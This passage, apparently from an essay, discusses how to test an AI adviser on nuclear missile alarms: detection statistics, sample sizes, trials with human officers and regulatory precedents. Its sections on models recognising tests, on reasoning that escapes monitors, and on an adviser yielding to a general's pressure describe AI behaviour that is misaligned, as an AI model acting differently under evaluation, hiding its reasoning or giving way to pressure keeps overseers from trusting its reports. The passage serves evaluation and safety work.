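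Let H be the share of real attacks that the adviser confirms, and F the share of false alarms that it wrongly confirms. If the adviser gives a probability, testers can count anything above a fixed level, such as 50 per cent, as a confirmation. The function z converts each share into a distance along a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(99%) is 2.33 and z(1%) is −2.33. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

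The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the adviser tells true alarms from false ones. The second, c, measures its bias, with negative values for a tendency to confirm alarms and positive values for a tendency to hold back.

| Adviser | Real attacks confirmed | False alarms confirmed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 99% | 20% | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Cautious | 80% | 1% | 3.2 | +0.7 |
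| Timid | 2% | 2% | 0 | +2.1 |

The eager and cautious advisers are equally good at telling real attacks from false alarms, but the eager one is more likely to treat any alarm as real. The timid adviser dismisses 98 per cent of false alarms, so it would have looked excellent on the Cold War cases, but it dismisses the same share of real attacks because it cannot tell the two apart.

A single accuracy score would hide this. If nine in ten test alarms are real, the eager adviser is right 97 per cent of the time and the cautious one 82 per cent. If nine in ten are false, the scores swap. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tested a model on building damage, warns of the same problem in tests that contain many severe cases.

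The lean also affects how a decision-maker should interpret an adviser's answer. If 30 per cent of alarms were real, the chance of attack would be 68 per cent after the eager adviser confirmed an alarm and 97 per cent after the cautious one did. If the adviser declined to confirm, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent with the eager adviser and 8 per cent with the cautious one. No test can settle which adviser is better, because that depends on the decision threshold.

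Real models differ in this way. On a test of when to use a software tool, two small models that Dong and colleagues compared had almost the same accuracy, 65 and 64 per cent when both kinds of case counted equally. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time. Of the 21 models with the clearest results on the physics questions, 18 were biased towards "no". When the researchers reversed the wording for 16 models, the bias in four turned out to be mostly towards the word "no" itself. Half the missile questions should therefore read "Is this an attack?" and half "Is this a false alarm?"

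The same study found that models responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly at all to its strength. That would be a serious fault in an adviser that has to distinguish a probability of 30 per cent from one of 99.8 per cent. All 44 models had 70 billion parameters or fewer, and most ran with reasoning switched off, so a current adviser may well do better. Whether it does is easy to check.

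The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much in real attacks as in false alarms. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative for when it doesn't. A perfect score makes z infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count. With that correction, an adviser that made no mistakes would get a d′ of 4.0 on 20 pairs and 5.2 on 100. When nearly all models catch every real case, as happened in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), differences in d′ reflect only their false alarms. Testers should therefore also publish the raw counts and the share of pairs in which the adviser gave the real alarm a higher probability than the false one.

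### Scoring the rest of the answer

An adviser can rank every pair correctly and still give badly wrong probabilities, so testers should also check its calibration, separately for quiet periods and crises.

The adviser should also earn credit for naming the fault that testers injected. It has to lose credit for naming a fault that isn't there, or it could score well by listing every possible malfunction each time. To test firmness, testers can use the same two continuations as in training, repeated demands and new radar evidence, and should publish both sets of results.

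Severe-weather warnings are a small example of scoring both kinds of error. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) replayed recorded US weather alerts to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also tested it on quiet cases that had no alert. With a neutral prompt and no access to the alerts, the assistant wrongly suggested that there was no hazard in 26 of 69 cases, but it never did so when it had access. Under the same neutral prompt, it also raised at least a minor alarm in 87.5 per cent of the quiet cases, a problem that a test using only real storms would have missed. The product's normal prompt, which included an instruction not to invent urgency, reduced these false alarms to zero.

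The study also shows how easily a test like this can go wrong. Ten apparent tsunami warnings in an early version of the data were nationwide test messages, much like the test data that appeared as real on NORAD's displays. An automatic search for reassuring phrases missed 53 of the 57 cases of false reassurance. Fadurudeen, who built the assistant, graded the answers alone and wrote the final grading rules after seeing a first set of results. The new rules lowered the finished product's error rate from 9.1 per cent to zero. The paper discloses all this and defends the change fairly persuasively. A military buying a nuclear adviser should still have outsiders set the grading rules before anyone runs the test.

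### What a perfect score can't rule out

An adviser with a failure rate of 1 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of handling 300 independent alarms without a mistake. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences on possible threats a year, an adviser that wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of false alarms would do so two or three times a year. As a rule of thumb, an adviser that makes no mistakes in n independent trials could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

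Those trials must also be independent, and versions of one story aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if answers within a group of related questions always rise and fall together, the whole group counts as a single observation. Three hundred trials made from 30 stories, with ten versions each, could then be worth only 30, and a perfect score would leave a failure rate of 10 per cent plausible. Partial correlation falls in between. For groups of m trials with correlation r, the standard adjustment is:

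effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 trials give about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 4 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error-bar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. That formula gives an error of zero after a perfect score.

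Engineers have the same difficulty with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used such a system as their example and found that assuming tests are independent can make a reliability estimate "extremely optimistic". In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they show that a flawless record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a very long run of successes may be a sign that the tests are repeating each other.

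Running each alarm only a few times would also hide failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) retested safety prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five attempts. Within 150 attempts, 16 per cent of these prompts produced at least one unsafe answer from a Qwen model, and 3.8 per cent did from a Gemma model. The overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, so it could not be used to tell how many prompts could fail.

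*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. It estimates how likely each test query is to cause a bad answer, then extrapolates from the worst ones to forecast failures across up to a thousand times more queries. For an adviser, this could identify the alarms most likely to fool it. But the forecasts only cover alarms of the same kind as those tested, and a real attack may be different.

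### When the adviser recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models read records of conversations and judged which came from tests. Given one test and one real conversation at random, they would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results show how well models can spot tests when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. They recommend publishing such scores alongside safety results.

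Models can also suspect a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The same paper cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. A result may therefore still be useful when the model recognises the test, but it is unclear how useful.

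Missile alarms make this worse because nearly every mass attack an adviser sees will be an exercise, so it can reasonably infer that any given one is probably a test. A model that becomes less careful when it makes that inference could be right thousands of times and then treat a real attack as another exercise.

Nobody should test an adviser by sending a simulated attack through the live warning system without notice. That would be the most realistic test, but it is roughly how the false alarm of November 1979 happened. A safer option is to replay recordings of ordinary shifts on a separate copy of the system, with simulated alarms inserted at unpredictable moments. Testers could also compare the adviser's answers about routine missile launches during exercises with its answers about similar launches in service. A military with access to the model's internals could also adjust its internal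 activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers did this, and the model then behaved as it did with real users.

### Reading the adviser's reasoning

Another possible check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In Tang and colleagues' study, that reasoning often still contained the right answer after the model had given way to a user. But this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

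*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier. Judging whether a satellite report has radar confirmation is probably easier than these problems, so an adviser could reach its verdict without writing down any useful reasoning.

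Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated models' inability to control their reasoning as a safeguard. By November, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they grow (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out, but an adviser needs very little reasoning to give in to a general.

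Matched pairs let testers check an adviser's stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the adviser writes that it doubts the attack because radar shows nothing, testers can make the radar show missiles and see whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written reason was not the real one, or was only part of it.

### Testing the adviser with the people who will use it

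The experiments on human judgement suggest that an accurate adviser can still make decisions worse, so testers should also give the same pairs of alarms to officers and former officials in realistic conditions. Some would work without an adviser, some with the AI, and some with the same briefing from a human analyst. The AI must be wrong about some of the alarms so that testers can see whether people catch its mistakes. Testers would score the final decisions as well as the adviser's answers. Forty officers judging six alarms each would produce 240 decisions, but from only 40 people, so the results would be much less precise than those for the model alone.

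A test that leaves out the confusion around a fault can fail to predict how people will react, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the American board that investigates air accidents, says Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator that reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that triggered it. In the real flights, the fault also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, and the crews didn't react as Boeing had assumed.

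That software acted on the controls rather than advising the pilots, but a test in which an officer calmly reads a briefing would repeat Boeing's mistake. The test should expose the officer to the siren, the open phone lines and the display that contradicts the adviser, all at once.

### How medicine and aviation approve such tools

Aviation regulators require manufacturers to classify each possible failure by its consequences, from minor to catastrophic, and to meet stricter requirements for the worse ones. Boeing rated the 737 MAX's unwanted nose-down movement as "major", two levels below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. An adviser's developer could similarly argue that a wrong confirmation isn't catastrophic because the president still decides. The 737 MAX crashes are a good reason to demand evidence that the president would catch the mistake.

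American medical regulators look at whether a professional can check the advice. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that makes recommendations to doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. Two of these are that it must not analyse medical images or sensor signals, and that it must let doctors review the basis for its advice so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA is also stricter about urgent predictions. It is lenient towards a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information, but fully regulates the same tool if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 version softened the treatment of urgent decisions, though the FDA will still consider how little time the doctor has and how automated the software is.

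By those standards, a nuclear adviser would be regulated, because it interprets sensor signals and a president with six minutes can't review much of its reasoning. But doctors eventually learn which patients had heart attacks, and regulators can withdraw a medical product that performs badly. Nobody would get that kind of feedback about a nuclear adviser, which is a reason to require more testing before use and to repeat it after every update.

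### Results that would favour each view

| View | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | The adviser discriminates poorly when the fault is new to it, or officers decide worse with it than without it |
| Reporting only | The adviser is discerning, calibrated and firm, and officers who hear its report respond sensibly to both halves of a pair |
| Leaning towards delay | Officers who hear an accurate report still fire on unconfirmed alarms, and a recommendation to wait stops most of them without making them doubt attacks that radar has confirmed |
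| Serving doctrine | The adviser's recommendation changes when the government's threshold changes, its probability does not, and a general's insistence moves neither |

There is some evidence that the last of these is technically possible. Dong and colleagues shifted the lean of four models with no significant change in their discernment. But a contractor or an intruder could shift an adviser's lean in the same way, and a test that measured only d′ would not detect it.

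More than one view could pass the test. An adviser that follows a stated threshold would recommend waiting if the government set that threshold high enough. The remaining dispute would be about who sets it. Supporters of exclusion could object that no simulator resembles a nuclear war, and no score would fully resolve that objection. The fairest response is probably to let them write some of the faults, and to keep them secret from the developer until the day of the test.
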